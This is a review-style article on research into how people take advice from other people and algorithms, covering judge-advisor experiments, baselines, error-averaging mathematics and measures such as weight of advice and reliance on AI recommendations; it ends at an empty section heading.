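# Does a Cue Improve Judgement? Research on Taking Advice from People and Algorithms

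## What a cue is and how its effect is tested

Research on advice-taking, part of the psychology of judgement, studies people who see an answer from another person or a machine before they settle on their own. In most experiments, a researcher asks a question with a known answer, shows the participant someone else's answer, and observes what the participant does next.

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, did this with students estimating the calories in foods. In the sample trial they print, a student has guessed 100 for an orange. The computer then lists five other people's guesses, picked at random from an earlier survey: 90, 84, 320, 140 and 50. The student enters a final estimate in a blank below the list.

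It is hard for the student to know what to write. The student could stay at 100 or move to the average of all six numbers, which is about 131 but drops to about 93 without the 320. The person who answered 320 may be the only one who has looked it up, but the student cannot tell, because the advisors are identified only by numbers (#26, #4, #19).

Showing people such a list is useful if their final judgement is better than it would have been without it, as it was in this experiment. Across 20 foods, the 34 students who worked in this way were off by an average of 91.2 calories in their first guesses and 76.2 in their final guesses, an improvement of about a sixth.

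It is easier to test whether a cue improves judgement when there is a right answer to measure against, so most of the experiments use matters of fact, such as dates, weights or sales figures. 徐 and 谢 (2009), in *决策过程中的建议采纳*, a Chinese-language review of the field, point out that many real decisions are matters of taste, like choosing clothes or a place to travel. These decisions have no right answer, so 徐 and 谢 suggest asking people how satisfied they are instead.

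The harder part of testing a cue is finding out how good the answer would have been without it. The same person can't answer the same question for the first time both with and without the cue, so researchers either ask for a first guess before showing the cue or put the question to other people who never see it. Both methods produce an *unaided judgement*, the answer someone gives without help.

### Three meanings of "cue"

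In advice-taking research, a *cue* is an answer or recommendation from another person or an algorithm (the *advisor*). The *judge* is the person who sees the cue, may use or ignore it, and then makes the final judgement. In the calorie experiment, the student is the judge, the five strangers are the advisors, and their numbers are the cues.

Psychologists also use "cue" for a piece of evidence in a judgement task. Dark clouds, for example, are a fairly good cue to rain. In experiments on cue learning, participants repeatedly see such cues, make a prediction each time, and gradually learn how far to trust each one. This literature is large, and the search behind a Brunswik Society bibliography (2022) found 315 references.

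The two senses of "cue" overlap, because an advisor's answer is itself a kind of evidence. Collins, Percy and colleagues (2011), in *Integrating Advice and Experience*, adapted a cue-learning task to find out how people work out which sources are credible. When participants had only advice to go on, they learned how reliable each source was in much the same way as people learn about ordinary signs. Advice still differs in practice because it already contains an answer. Someone who sees dark clouds has to work out a forecast from them, while someone who is told "it will rain" can simply repeat that, and so risks copying a wrong answer whole.

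In research on attention, a cue is a mark, such as an arrow or a flash, that shows a person where to look. Unlike a cue in research on advice-taking, it need not carry any opinion about what the person will find there. Some cues fit both senses. A box that software draws on an X-ray shows the radiologist where to look, and it also amounts to advice that something in the box is suspicious.

### The judge-advisor system

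The standard experiment is the *judge-advisor system*, in which an advisor informs a judge, who alone decides. Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced it in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* because they thought earlier research on groups and on individuals had missed a common situation. Psychologists who studied groups mostly studied groups of equals, like a committee that has to agree, and those who studied individuals gave one person a problem to solve alone. Neither design fits a patient who listens to a doctor and then decides about surgery, because two people take part but only one decides.

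Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, lists purchases, money, medicine and law among the areas where people routinely take advice but make the decision themselves. Koehler and Beauregard (2006), in *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, cite a survey in which over 90% of university students said they consult others when making important decisions.

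The same arrangement is common in organisations. Nine years before Sniezek and Buckley, Brehmer and Hagafors (1986) proposed a way of studying it in *Use of experts in complex decision making*. They studied staff work, in which experts do the preparatory work for someone who then decides. According to 徐 and 谢, Brehmer and Hagafors held that advice simplifies a hard problem for the decision maker, and so can improve the decision even when the advice is not very precise.

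This improves answers in a different way from the calorie experiment, where the students could all make some guess about an orange and other people's guesses helped because errors in different directions partly cancel out. A manager with a staff may gain mainly because the problem has become small enough to handle. The baseline also differs, because without the cue the student would have made an ordinary guess, while the manager might have had to rush the problem or drop parts of it.

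Researchers use the judge-advisor system with two kinds of question, which Bonaccio and Dalal (2006), in *Advice taking and decision-making*, a review of the field, call judgement tasks and choice tasks. In a judgement task the answer is a number, and a typical trial runs like this:

1. The experimenter, who has usually assigned the roles at random, gives the judge and the advisor the same question and the same information.
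2. The judge writes down a first estimate. The advisor writes one too, without knowing the judge's.
3. The judge sees the advisor's estimate.
4. The judge gives a final estimate. It can be the first number again, the advisor's number, or anything else.

The experimenter then compares the first and final estimates with the truth, usually by absolute error, the distance between estimate and truth regardless of direction. Researchers also use the first estimate, the advice and the final estimate to calculate how far the judge moved towards the advisor. This measure, the *weight of advice*, runs from 0 for a judge who ignores the advice to 1 for a judge who adopts it.

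A choice task has the same steps, but the judge picks one of several answers instead of estimating a number. The advisor then recommends an answer, and the judge picks again. The score is the share of questions the judge gets right. Choices show the effect of advice in less detail than numbers do, because a judge cannot move part of the way towards the recommended answer. If the judge had already picked that answer, picking it again doesn't show whether the advice had any influence.

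Experimenters vary almost everything else. They may give the judge one advisor or several, charge for the advice, let the judge decide whether to ask for it, or let judge and advisor meet. Often no advisor is present, and the experimenter shows the judge answers collected from other people, as Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel did.

Using advisors who are not part of the experiment is convenient, and it isolates the effect of the answer itself from the effect of the person giving it. But Sniezek and two colleagues complained in 2004 that such advisors can neither react to the judge nor try to influence them. Treffenstädt adds that even the studies with live advisors, including Sniezek's own, gave them no way to respond to what the judge did. Outside the laboratory, an advisor whose advice is ignored may take offence or stop offering it, and some researchers suspect that judges make small concessions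 to advice partly to prevent this. According to 徐 and 谢, judges who could talk freely with their advisors face to face trusted them more and were more willing to take their advice. Laboratory measurements of how much people use a stranger's estimate are therefore a poor guide to how much they will use a colleague's.

The advice in these experiments is also thin. Chang (2014), in *Is It Best to Have It All*, sets out five kinds of advice that Reeshad Dalal and Silvia Bonaccio distinguish:

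- a recommendation for an option
- a recommendation against one
- neutral information about the options
- help with how to go about deciding
- emotional support

People welcomed all five and responded best to neutral information. A cue in the judge-advisor system is nearly always the first kind, or a bare number. An experiment on cues therefore tests the effect of giving the judge an answer. It does not show whether other help, such as better information, would have been more useful.

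Steps 2 and 3 can also be reversed. In the *judge-first order*, the judge answers, sees the cue and then may revise, as in the list above. In the *advice-first order*, the judge sees the cue before forming an answer. For example, Koehler and Beauregard had some students guess the year of events such as the completion of the Empire State Building before seeing another person's guess, and had others guess after seeing it. Some papers call the advice-first order "cued" or "dependent". Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, call the two orders "independent-then-revise" and "dependent".

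The order affects what a researcher can measure. A judge-first experiment records an unaided judgement for every question, so the researcher can see exactly what changed. An advice-first experiment has no such record, so the researcher needs a separate group who answer without advice. But Koehler and Beauregard warn that asking people for an estimate both before and after they see the advice may alter how they use it. The judge-first order also differs from life outside the laboratory, where people do not usually write down a first answer before they listen to anyone.

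An experimenter can go further and prevent the judge from forming a view. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel did this with a second group of students by replacing the name of the food with a letter, so the students had to estimate the calorie value of "D".

### Sniezek and Buckley's experiment

Sniezek and Buckley's own experiment was a choice task in which judges answered multiple-choice questions on business knowledge. Each judge had two advisors, real participants who gave recommendations but could not react to how the judge used them.

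Some judges first chose an answer on their own, then received the two recommendations and chose again. Others received the recommendations before making any choice.

徐 and 谢 report that judges who had heard from two advisors chose the right answer significantly more often than judges who decided alone. Among the judges with advice, those who had first made an independent choice were significantly more accurate in the end than those who had not.

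The first result is the basic reason to give people a cue, and the second is a warning about when to give it. The first compares advice with no advice, while the second compares two ways of receiving advice. Together they do not show that judges who saw advice first did better than people who received none. Someone choosing between showing a cue early and showing none needs that comparison.

A plausible explanation for why an early cue does less good is that it keeps the judge from forming an independent opinion. A judge who has already answered has three views to work with, and formed their own without any influence from the two advisors. If both advisors recommend the same wrong option, a judge who has already chosen something else has a reason to hesitate, while a judge with no answer yet may simply see two people agreeing. If this is right, the harm should be greatest where judges know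 a fair amount themselves, since an independent guess from someone who knows nothing adds little. Later experiments on order, most of them with numerical questions, have had more mixed results.

The paper's title uses the term "cognitive conflict", which Dhami and Olsson (2008), in *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm*, trace to the psychologist Kenneth Hammond. In 1965, Hammond built on Brunswik's work to explain disagreement between people judging the same thing. Such people may want the same outcome and share the same values but interpret the evidence differently. With two advisors and one judge, this kind of conflict arises whenever the advisors recommend different options, and the judge has to settle it.

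According to Chang's summary, the judges' confidence was highest when they expected the advisors to agree and the advisors did, and it fell dramatically when the advisors disagreed. Some of that fall is reasonable, because if two advisors pick different options, at least one of them is wrong, whereas two who agree may both be right. But advisors who agree may also both be wrong, particularly if they learned the same mistake from the same source, so a judge's confidence after unanimous advice is weak evidence that the advice has helped.

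The advisors' confidence mattered as well as the judge's. Sniezek and Buckley found, as Koehler and Beauregard report, that judges were more likely to rely on a highly confident advisor than on a less confident one. 徐 and 谢 describe this as a rule of thumb in which people take confidence as a sign of ability and knowledge. The rule makes some sense, but on their account an advisor's confidence predicts whether judges will take the advice regardless of how good the advice is. A judge who faces two conflicting recommendations and has had no chance to work out an answer alone is badly placed to notice when the more confident advisor is wrong.

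## Choosing a baseline and working out how much a cue could help

Seeing other people's guesses cut the average error of Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's students from 91.2 calories to 76.2, so the cue helped compared with no cue. Averaging the six numbers on each student's screen would have cut the error to 55.2, so the students got about two-fifths of the improvement that averaging would have given them.

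Both comparisons use the same 34 students and the same answers. Which one matters depends on what would happen without the cue. For a food website that can only show visitors other people's guesses or show them nothing, the relevant comparison is the drop from 91.2 to 76.2. If the website could also show the average of those guesses, 76.2 would be a poor result.

### Four baselines

Researchers can compare a judge who has seen a cue with:

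- the judge unaided, to find out whether showing the cue is better than showing nothing
- the advisor alone, to find out whether the judge adds anything to the advice
- the better of the two, to find out whether the combination beats its stronger half
- the average of both, to find out whether the judge combines opinions better than a formula would

In an experiment in *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), the measured benefit of advice depends on the baseline. Yaniv asked 30 students for the dates of historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal, then showed them each question again with another student's answer. The students' first answers were off by 56.2 years on average, the advice by 49.6, and their final answers by 44.8. The average error of the final answers was therefore 20% lower than that of the first answers, but only about 10% lower than that of the advice.

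"The better of the two" usually means the person with the lower average error, who in Yaniv's experiment was the advisor. It can also mean whichever answer was closer on each question. That standard is much harder to meet, and unfair, because nobody can know which answer is closer without knowing the truth.

The advisor-alone baseline matters most when the advice is very good. In an experiment in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, participants estimated how many people were in photographs of crowds, and the advice was always the correct number. Anyone who copied it would have made no errors, so improvement on the first guess shows how willing people were to take advice, but very little about whether cues improve judgement. In *Social information use in adolescents*, second estimates were closer to the truth than first ones, but the experimenters had arranged for most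 of the advice to point towards the truth.

In one of Yaniv's experiments, by contrast, the advice looked like another student's estimate, but a computer had made it by moving the judge's own first answer up or down by 15 to 75 years. Half of this advice pointed towards the truth and half pointed away, so it had no information in it. The judges still used it, and their error went from 65.6 years to 63.4, not a significant change.

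None of the four baselines measures how well the judge could have done by using everything on the screen. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) point out that most studies check whether judges beat their own first answers or the better single source. They add a comparison with the best achievable answer, because a judge can pass both of the usual tests and still waste most of the advice. The mathematics for working out that answer comes below.

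### A second look without advice

In the judge-first order, the judge gets both a cue and a second chance to think about the question, so the difference between the first and final answers reflects the effects of both. Separating them requires a control group that answers the same question twice without seeing advice in between. Most studies of advice, including Yaniv's, have no such group.

Herzog and Hertwig (2009) ran something close to this baseline in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, a study of whether people could usefully advise themselves. They asked 101 students at the University of Basel to date 40 historical events, without telling them they would have to answer again. One group then simply gave second estimates, which were almost exactly as accurate as the first. Averaging each student's two answers reduced the error by only 0.3 percentage points.

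The other group had to assume that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and then give a different estimate. Averaging their two answers reduced the error by 4.1 points. Herzog and Hertwig also averaged each student's first answer with that of another student picked at random, which reduced the error by 7.1 points.

On questions like these, then, a second look by itself barely improves judgement, so probably very little of the 20% improvement in Yaniv's experiment came from it. The judges given made-up advice also had a second look and barely improved, but this is weaker evidence, because the half of the advice that pointed the wrong way could have cancelled out a gain from reconsidering.

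The 4.1 points are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to credit the advisor. A cue that disagrees with the judge may prompt the judge to look for reasons why the first answer was wrong, as Herzog and Hertwig's instructions did. Some of the benefit would then come from the disagreement, however accurate the advisor was, and a simple instruction to think again might produce it without any advisor. Historical dates are also unusually poorly suited to a second look, because a person who doesn't remember a date has nothing to re-examine, whereas a radiologist can go back to the X-ray. A second-look control could easily matter in tasks like the radiologist's, and leaving it out is harder to excuse there.

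### The same people or different people

When judges answer before and after seeing a cue, each judge serves as their own control. This *within-person* design needs fewer participants because differences in knowledge between people do not affect the comparison.

Using the first answer as the baseline can hide a lack of effort as well as the effect of a second look. A judge who knows that help is coming may not try very hard on the first answer, which makes the cue look more useful than it is. Yaniv guarded against this by telling students about the second phase only after they had answered all the questions. In the calorie experiment, the advice appeared straight after each guess, so from the second question onwards the students knew they would get a second try.

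Another kind of within-person design gives the same people a cue on some questions and not on others. In *How Expert Advice Influences Decision Making*, participants in a brain scanner estimated the rents of New York apartments, sometimes with an expert's advice, sometimes with a novice's and sometimes with none. People may learn from the cues in this design. After seeing several expert estimates, a participant probably has a better idea of New York rents in general, and so does better on the questions without advice. The cue would then look less useful than it is.

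A *between-group* design avoids this by giving the cue to some people and not to others. Li and Liu, for example, compared people who exchanged estimates and the evidence behind them with a control treatment, and found that the exchange improved their judgement. Because people differ in what they know, the experimenter needs larger groups to separate the effect of the cue from chance differences between the groups. Without a first answer from each judge, the experimenter also can't work out the weight of advice.

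An experiment with three groups would fill most of these gaps. One group would answer once, another would answer twice without a cue, and the third would answer, see the cue and revise. The experimenter could also score the advisor's answers and the averages without collecting more data.

### Why averaging reduces error

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel describe an estimate as the sum of the truth, a constant bias and a random error. Someone who always guesses too high has a positive bias. Random error varies from question to question, pushing some estimates up and others down.

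Averaging two people's estimates reduces random error, because one person's overestimate will sometimes offset the other's underestimate. It doesn't reduce a bias they share. If both overestimate by 20 calories, their average is also 20 calories too high.

In *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (2006), Richard Larrick and Jack Soll called it *bracketing* when two estimates fall on different sides of the truth. Herzog and Hertwig give a simple example. Suppose the true value is 100 and two people guess 110 and 120. Their errors are 10 and 20, so picking one guess at random gives an expected error of 15. Averaging the guesses also gives an error of 15. If the second guess is 80 instead of 120, the individual errors are the same, but the average is 95, which is off by only 5.

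When two people's estimates are averaged, the error of the result is never larger than the average of their two errors, and it is smaller whenever one estimate is too high and the other too low. Many people don't expect this. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, described a committee of five forecasters whose typical errors were 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people per film, and asked 96 adults how large the error would be if they averaged all five forecasts. Sixty-seven answered 30, but that is the worst case, which happens only if all five err in the same direction every time.

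The guarantee compares the average only with the typical opinion, and a judge with one advisor may be much better than typical. Herzog and Hertwig worked out when averaging improves on the judge's own answer. Advice on the same side of the truth as the judge's answer has to be closer to the truth, but advice on the other side helps as long as its error is less than three times the judge's. If the truth is 100 and the first guess is 110, advice of 80 helps because it gives an average of 95, while advice of 70 gives an average of 90, which is as far off as the first guess.

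In the data on historical dates, two students' estimates fell on opposite sides of the true date only 17.6% of the time. The figure would have been 50% if their errors had been independent and unbiased. This is one reason a second person's opinion was worth only 7.1 points.

### How much weight the advice deserves

The usual way to turn this into numbers is to use squared error, because the expected squared error is the bias squared plus the variance of the random error. (The standard deviation, or SD, is the square root of the variance, and gives the size of a typical random error.) Suppose a judge with error SD $\sigma_J$ gives weight $w$ to an advisor with error SD $\sigma_A$, and weight $1-w$ to their own answer. If neither has a bias, the error variance of the final answer is

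$$(1-w)^2\sigma_J^2 + w^2\sigma_A^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\,\sigma_J\sigma_A$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. When the errors are independent, $\rho$ is zero and the last term disappears. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive the best weight for that case:

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_J^2}{\sigma_J^2+\sigma_A^2}$$

The more error the judge makes relative to the advisor, the more weight the advice should get. If the advisor's error variance is 1 and the judge's is 3, the advice should get 75%. With correlated errors, the best weight becomes

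$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_J^2-\rho\,\sigma_J\sigma_A}{\sigma_J^2+\sigma_A^2-2\rho\,\sigma_J\sigma_A}$$

The table shows the error SD of a judge's final answer after advice from one of two advisors: a peer who is as accurate as the judge (SD 10), or an advisor whose errors are half the size (SD 5). The judge's own errors have an SD of 10, and the judge gives the advice a weight of 30%, which is about what people typically give.

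| Advisor | Judge unaided | 30% weight on advice | Equal weighting | Advisor alone | Best weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer, independent errors | 10 | 7.6 | 7.1 | 10 | 7.1 (50% on advice) |
| Better advisor, independent errors | 10 | 7.2 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 4.5 (80%) |
| Peer, errors correlated at 0.5 | 10 | 8.9 | 8.7 | 10 | 8.7 (50%) |
| Better advisor, errors correlated at 0.5 | 10 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 (100%) |

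A judge who gives an independent peer's advice only 30% of the weight ends up with an error of 7.6, compared with 7.1 for perfect use of the advice. Discounting a peer's opinion does little harm, since the judge still gets about four-fifths of the possible gain.

With the better advisor, the judge who gives the advice 30% weight has an error of 7.2, compared with 4.5 under the best weighting. The judge would have done better to use the advisor's estimate alone, which has an error of 5.0. A before-and-after comparison does not show this, because the judge still improves, and by slightly more than with a peer.

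A peer's opinion helps much less when the peer's errors are correlated with the judge's. At a correlation of 0.5, even perfect weighting only reduces the judge's error from 10 to 8.7, and the judge who gives the opinion 30% weight gets to 8.9. The weighting hardly matters because the advice adds little to what the judge already knows.

In the bottom row, the better advisor's errors also correlate with the judge's at 0.5, and the best weight on the advice is 100%. The advisor already knows what the judge knows, so the judge's answer adds only noise. At a higher correlation, the formula gives a weight above 100%, which means the best answer lies beyond the advice, on the side away from the judge's own answer.

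Shared biases limit the gain from averaging, much as correlated errors do. Suppose two peers each have a random error SD of 8 and both tend to guess 6 too high, so that each is typically off by 10. Averaging their guesses reduces the typical error to 8.2. If one of them tends to guess 6 too low instead, averaging reduces it to 5.7, because the biases also cancel.

### Averaging, choosing or weighting

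The best weight is easy to calculate if $\sigma_J$ and $\sigma_A$ are known, but a real judge doesn't know them. In 2009 Soll and Larrick proposed a model of when people in this position should average two opinions and when they should choose the one they think is better. According to Bednarik and Schultze's summary, the better strategy depends on how much the two people differ in ability, how likely the judge is to notice who is better, and how much their opinions overlap.

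Averaging people's estimates is better than choosing one person's in most situations. According to Mannes and colleagues, including Soll and Larrick, averaging is better when people differ little or moderately in expertise, when their estimates bracket the truth fairly often, and when the judge has at most a moderate chance of identifying the best person. Choosing is better when the difference in expertise is large and easy to see. For example, if someone has a cardiac arrest in a restaurant, the other diners should look for a doctor rather than pool everyone's opinions. The advantage of averaging also shrinks when judge and advisor share a bias, because averaging then cancels less error.

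Bednarik and Schultze find that averaging two opinions beats relying on the better one until one person's error variance is three times the other's, which is an SD about 1.7 times as large. The gap in the table is larger than this, so a judge who knows that the advisor is better should follow the advisor. A judge who is unsure who is better would have to pick the advisor about 92% of the time to beat averaging on squared error, given the numbers in the table (independent errors, SDs of 10 and 5) and assuming the wrong picks fall at random. A judge who picks correctly four times out of five should therefore average, even though the advisor is twice as accurate.

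Past success can be a poor guide to who is more accurate. In January 2006, the *Wall Street Journal* published forecasts from a panel of roughly 50 economists. Sung Won Sohn had been the best forecaster over the previous six months, but over the next six months Sohn ranked 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation. Mannes and colleagues, who describe this case, propose averaging the three to six people with the best records. This did better than following the top person and at least as well as averaging everyone.

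Bednarik and Schultze think that Soll and Larrick left out the most useful option, which is to give more weight to the better opinion without ignoring the other. They show that this works even when the judge's idea of who is better is only roughly right. If the judge's error is 1.5 times as large as the advisor's, weighting beats averaging even if the judge misjudges the difference by 50% in either direction. A judge who gets the weights wrong still uses some of what the better person knew, all of which is lost by picking the wrong person. Averaging is still the safer choice when the two people are close in ability or hard to tell apart.

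Their model assumes that neither person is biased and that their errors are independent. Assuming independence makes weighting and averaging look better than they should compared with choosing, as the table's correlated rows suggest. The conclusion probably holds if the errors are mildly correlated, but not if the correlation is as strong as 0.5 and the gap in ability is large.

### How much more advisors add

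Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel ran a simulation to find out how useful the other opinions in their experiment were. They drew random samples of one to six opinions, averaged each sample and measured how far the averages were from the truth.

| Opinions averaged | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error (calories) | 91.2 | 74.1 | 66.8 | 62.5 | 58.8 | 55.2 |

The second opinion provides almost half of the total gain, and the sixth reduces the error by 3.6 calories. The students had six opinions each and finished with an error of 76.2 calories, slightly worse than a plain average of any two opinions.

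If the students' errors had been independent and unbiased, the error of the average should have fallen roughly with the square root of the number of opinions, to about 37 with six opinions. The actual error was 55.2. Part of the gap probably comes from errors the students shared, such as a common belief about which foods are fattening, and part from wild guesses, like the 320 for an orange, which can shift a small average a lot.

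Shared errors limit how much advisors can help, however many there are. If many peers with an SD of 10 all have errors correlated at 0.5, the error of their average approaches 7.1 but never falls below it. A judge reaches the same error with a single independent peer, as in the first row of the earlier table.

For this reason it can be better to consult someone less skilled who thinks differently. In *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) worked out the error of any weighted average of any number of people's judgements, allowing for bias and correlation. They found that a group does best when its members' judgements are as negatively correlated as possible, which is better than independence. They compare this to a financial portfolio in which some assets do well when others do badly. They also found that averaging nearly always beats trying to pick the best member,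 even when people are biased. When they reanalysed an experiment in which people had made biased predictions about sports results, the crowd was not particularly accurate, but it was still better than the individuals in it.

Finding people whose errors differ is harder than finding more people. A model in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* attributes the correlation between experts to five factors, the most important being how much the pieces of evidence themselves overlap. Two doctors who look at different symptoms will still tend to make the same mistake if the symptoms usually appear together.

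The arithmetic also works differently when the answers are probabilities. Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, found that averaging the estimates of two to six people brought a substantial improvement, and that averaging two people's estimates was more useful than averaging one person's estimates from two occasions. But the averages became underconfident, meaning too close to 50%. If several people with separate evidence each think a statement is 70% likely to be true, the actual probability is higher, because each has a reason to believe it that the others lack, but their average is still 70%. The average is a good guide to whether the statement is more likely true than false, but someone who needs the actual probability has to move the average further from 50%.

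### Which standard is fair to the judge

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel treat equal weighting as the standard and call the students' reluctance to use it a waste of information. They have a good case, because the advisors were anonymous and came from the same population, so the students had no reason to think they knew more than any particular advisor.

But a student does know how sure they feel. Someone who has counted calories for years should not give their own guess for an orange the same weight as five random ones. Equal weighting can be a good policy across many students and foods but wrong for a particular student and food. The students also earned a bonus for each answer within 15% of the truth, however far off their other answers were. The answer most likely to land in that range is not always the one with the smallest average error.

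Researchers also disagree about whether the choice of error measure matters. Bednarik and Schultze say that switching from squared to absolute error changes the size of their results but not which strategy does best. Davis-Stober and colleagues warn that it can change the conclusions of their model. Both can be right, because Bednarik and Schultze assume that errors follow a bell curve, and they don't when people make guesses like 320 for an orange.

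Yaniv used a different standard in the 2004 experiment, working out from the true dates how much weight the advice should have had on each question. This averaged 0.44, while the students had given the advice a weight of 0.27. No judge could have followed this standard, because it depends on knowing the answer, and Bednarik and Schultze insist that a fair benchmark must be one that can be set in advance. When Yaniv added 0.17 to the weight of advice on every question, the answers improved by only 3–6%, which was not significant. Yaniv concluded that considering another opinion at all matters more than weighting it correctly, and the table above supports this for peers.

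*Context of advice*, a thesis chapter on why people discount advice, raises a more basic objection. Equal weighting is right only if the advisor is exactly as reliable as the judge, and many experiments don't report enough to tell. A judge should give no weight to advice from a random number generator and more than half to advice from an expert. Researchers therefore can't call a weight of 30% a mistake until someone has measured how good the advisor is.

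The chapter also argues that discounting advice is sensible in ordinary life. If Sally asks a colleague, Hanan, whether to apply for a promotion, Hanan may want the job and so discourage her. Hanan may also have thought about it for only ten seconds, or Sally may misunderstand the answer. None of these problems affects Sally's opinion of her own prospects. People who have spent their lives taking advice under these conditions could reasonably be somewhat cautious in a laboratory, even though the experimenter has removed these problems.

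This plausibly explains why people discount advice, but it is a less convincing defence of doing so once they have evidence about the advisor. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011), Soll and Mannes gave people feedback on how accurate past judgements had been. Given the same feedback, participants often averaged two estimates from other people, but often ignored advice when one of the estimates was their own. Distrust of strangers does not obviously explain this difference, since it should apply just as much when both estimates come from strangers.

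Zonca and colleagues tried to rule out reasons people might have for discounting advice. They had 89 people judge the direction in which dots were moving on a screen, with advice from seven artificial advisors who differed in accuracy and in how well their confidence tracked it. The advisors had no motive to deceive, and participants saw the right answer after every trial. In one of the two experiments, participants also read a description of the advisor's abilities and their own. The benchmark was the best answer a *Bayesian* calculation could reach, weighing each piece of information on the screen by its reliability. That information included both parties' confidence on that trial, so the benchmark did not penalise judges who were rightly sure of their own answer for keeping it.

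People adjusted to the different advisors, and their accuracy generally improved. It still fell well short of the benchmark, mostly because they gave too much weight to their own judgement and confidence. The shortfall persisted among those who had read the descriptions. It was largest with the best advisors, where, by calculation, discounting advice reduces accuracy the most.

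## Measuring how far people use advice and how much they gain

For numerical answers, researchers measure how far a judge uses a cue by calculating the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose a judge first says 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 112. The judge has moved 12 of the 40 units toward the advice, so the weight on the advice is 12/40, or 0.3. The final answer is an average with 70% of the weight on the judge's own estimate and 30% on the advice. The weight doesn't show how the judge reached the final answer, because someone who thought again and reached 112 without considering the advice would get the same weight.

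### Problems with the weight of advice

If the advice is also 100, the formula divides by zero and there is no weight. This happened on 4% to 6% of questions in three experiments on advice to pairs of people, reported in *Why dyads heed advice less than individuals do* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2019). These questions had to be left out of the average weights, so the averages omit every case in which the advisor confirmed the judge's answer.

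Advice close to the first estimate causes a different problem, because a small change can produce an extreme weight. If the advice is 102 and a judge who likes round numbers goes from 100 to 105, the weight is 2.5. If the judge goes to 95, it is −2.5. Either change may have had nothing to do with the advice, but it counts about as much as eight ordinary answers with a weight of 0.3.

Researchers usually change every weight above 1 to 1 and every weight below 0 to 0. In the experiments on pairs, this affected about 5% of the weights in the first experiment and 3% in the last. It keeps a few extreme values from dominating the average, but it gives a judge who moved away from the advice the same weight of 0 as one who ignored it. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) point out in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* that the average can then never be negative, which biases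 the results towards finding that people take advice. If one judge moves 30% of the way towards the advice and another moves the same distance away from it, the average weight is 0, but a researcher who changes negative weights to 0 will report 0.15.

Some papers reverse the scale. In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky use an index that is 1 when judges keep their own opinion and 0 when they adopt the advice. The index uses absolute distances, so a judge who goes past advice of 140 to 152 gets the same score as one who stops short at 128.

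The most serious problem is that very different behaviour can produce the same average weight. A mean of 0.3 could come from judges who all move 30% of the way towards the advice, or from judges who copy it on 30% of questions and ignore it on the rest. In Yaniv's experiment on historical dates, the mean was 0.27, but 58% of the individual weights were 0.3 or lower, 20% were around 0.5 and 22% were 0.7 or higher.

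This affects accuracy. The judge and the equally accurate peer from the previous section make independent errors of typical size 10. If the judge always moves 30% of the way toward the peer's estimate, the error falls to 7.6. If the judge copies the peer on a random 30% of questions, the error stays at 10, because every final answer is still one person's guess. Copying only when the peer is likely to know more could bring the error below 10, but the average weight would not show this either.

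### When the answer is a choice

When the judge picks one of several answers, researchers count switches instead of calculating a weight. Whether a switch was a good idea depends on who was right. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, use a scheme that Schemmer and colleagues developed for advice from AI systems, and it works equally well for human advisors. It has four outcomes:

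| First answer | Advice | Judge switches to the advice | Judge keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correct reliance on the advice | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

The table leaves out cases in which judge and advisor agree, because these reveal nothing about reliance.

Suppose a doctor must make a yes-or-no diagnosis from each of 100 people's X-rays. The doctor alone is right in 70 cases and the advice is right in 80. They disagree in 34 cases, of which the advice is right in 22 and the doctor in 12. They agree in the other 66, and are both right in 58 of those and both wrong in 8.

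Now suppose the doctor adopts 40% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice where the two disagree. The doctor gains 8.8 cases and loses 2.4, for a final score of 70 + 8.8 − 2.4 = 76.4, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the advice alone.

The doctor has some ability to tell right advice from wrong, since right advice was twice as likely to produce a switch. Switching at random in the same number of cases would have raised the score to only 73.3. But even if the doctor rejected all the wrong advice, adopting only 40% of the right advice would give a score of 78.8, which is still below the advisor's.

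Counting agreement overstates how much the same doctor relies on the advice. The final answers match the advice in about 77 cases, but they would have matched in 66 even if the doctor had never seen the advice.

Many studies still use measures that mix cases where the judge first agreed with the advice and cases where the judge first disagreed. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should. Ten of them counted every final answer that matched wrong advice as over-reliance, and every rejection of right advice as under-reliance, whatever the judge had first thought. By that method, the doctor over-relies in 10.4 of the 20 cases with wrong advice (52%) and under-relies in 13.2 of the 80 cases with right advice (17%). These rates make over-reliance look like the main problem, but in the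 cases where the doctor first disagreed with the advice, the doctor adopts 20% of the wrong advice and rejects 60% of the right advice. The doctor therefore loses far more correct answers by rejecting right advice than by adopting wrong advice.

Identifying the four outcomes requires a first answer, so 20 of the 22 studies had people decide before they saw the advice. The scheme also works best with only two possible answers. With more, the judge and advisor may disagree and both be wrong, or the judge may switch to a third answer, and the table doesn't cover these cases.

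### How much weight people give advice

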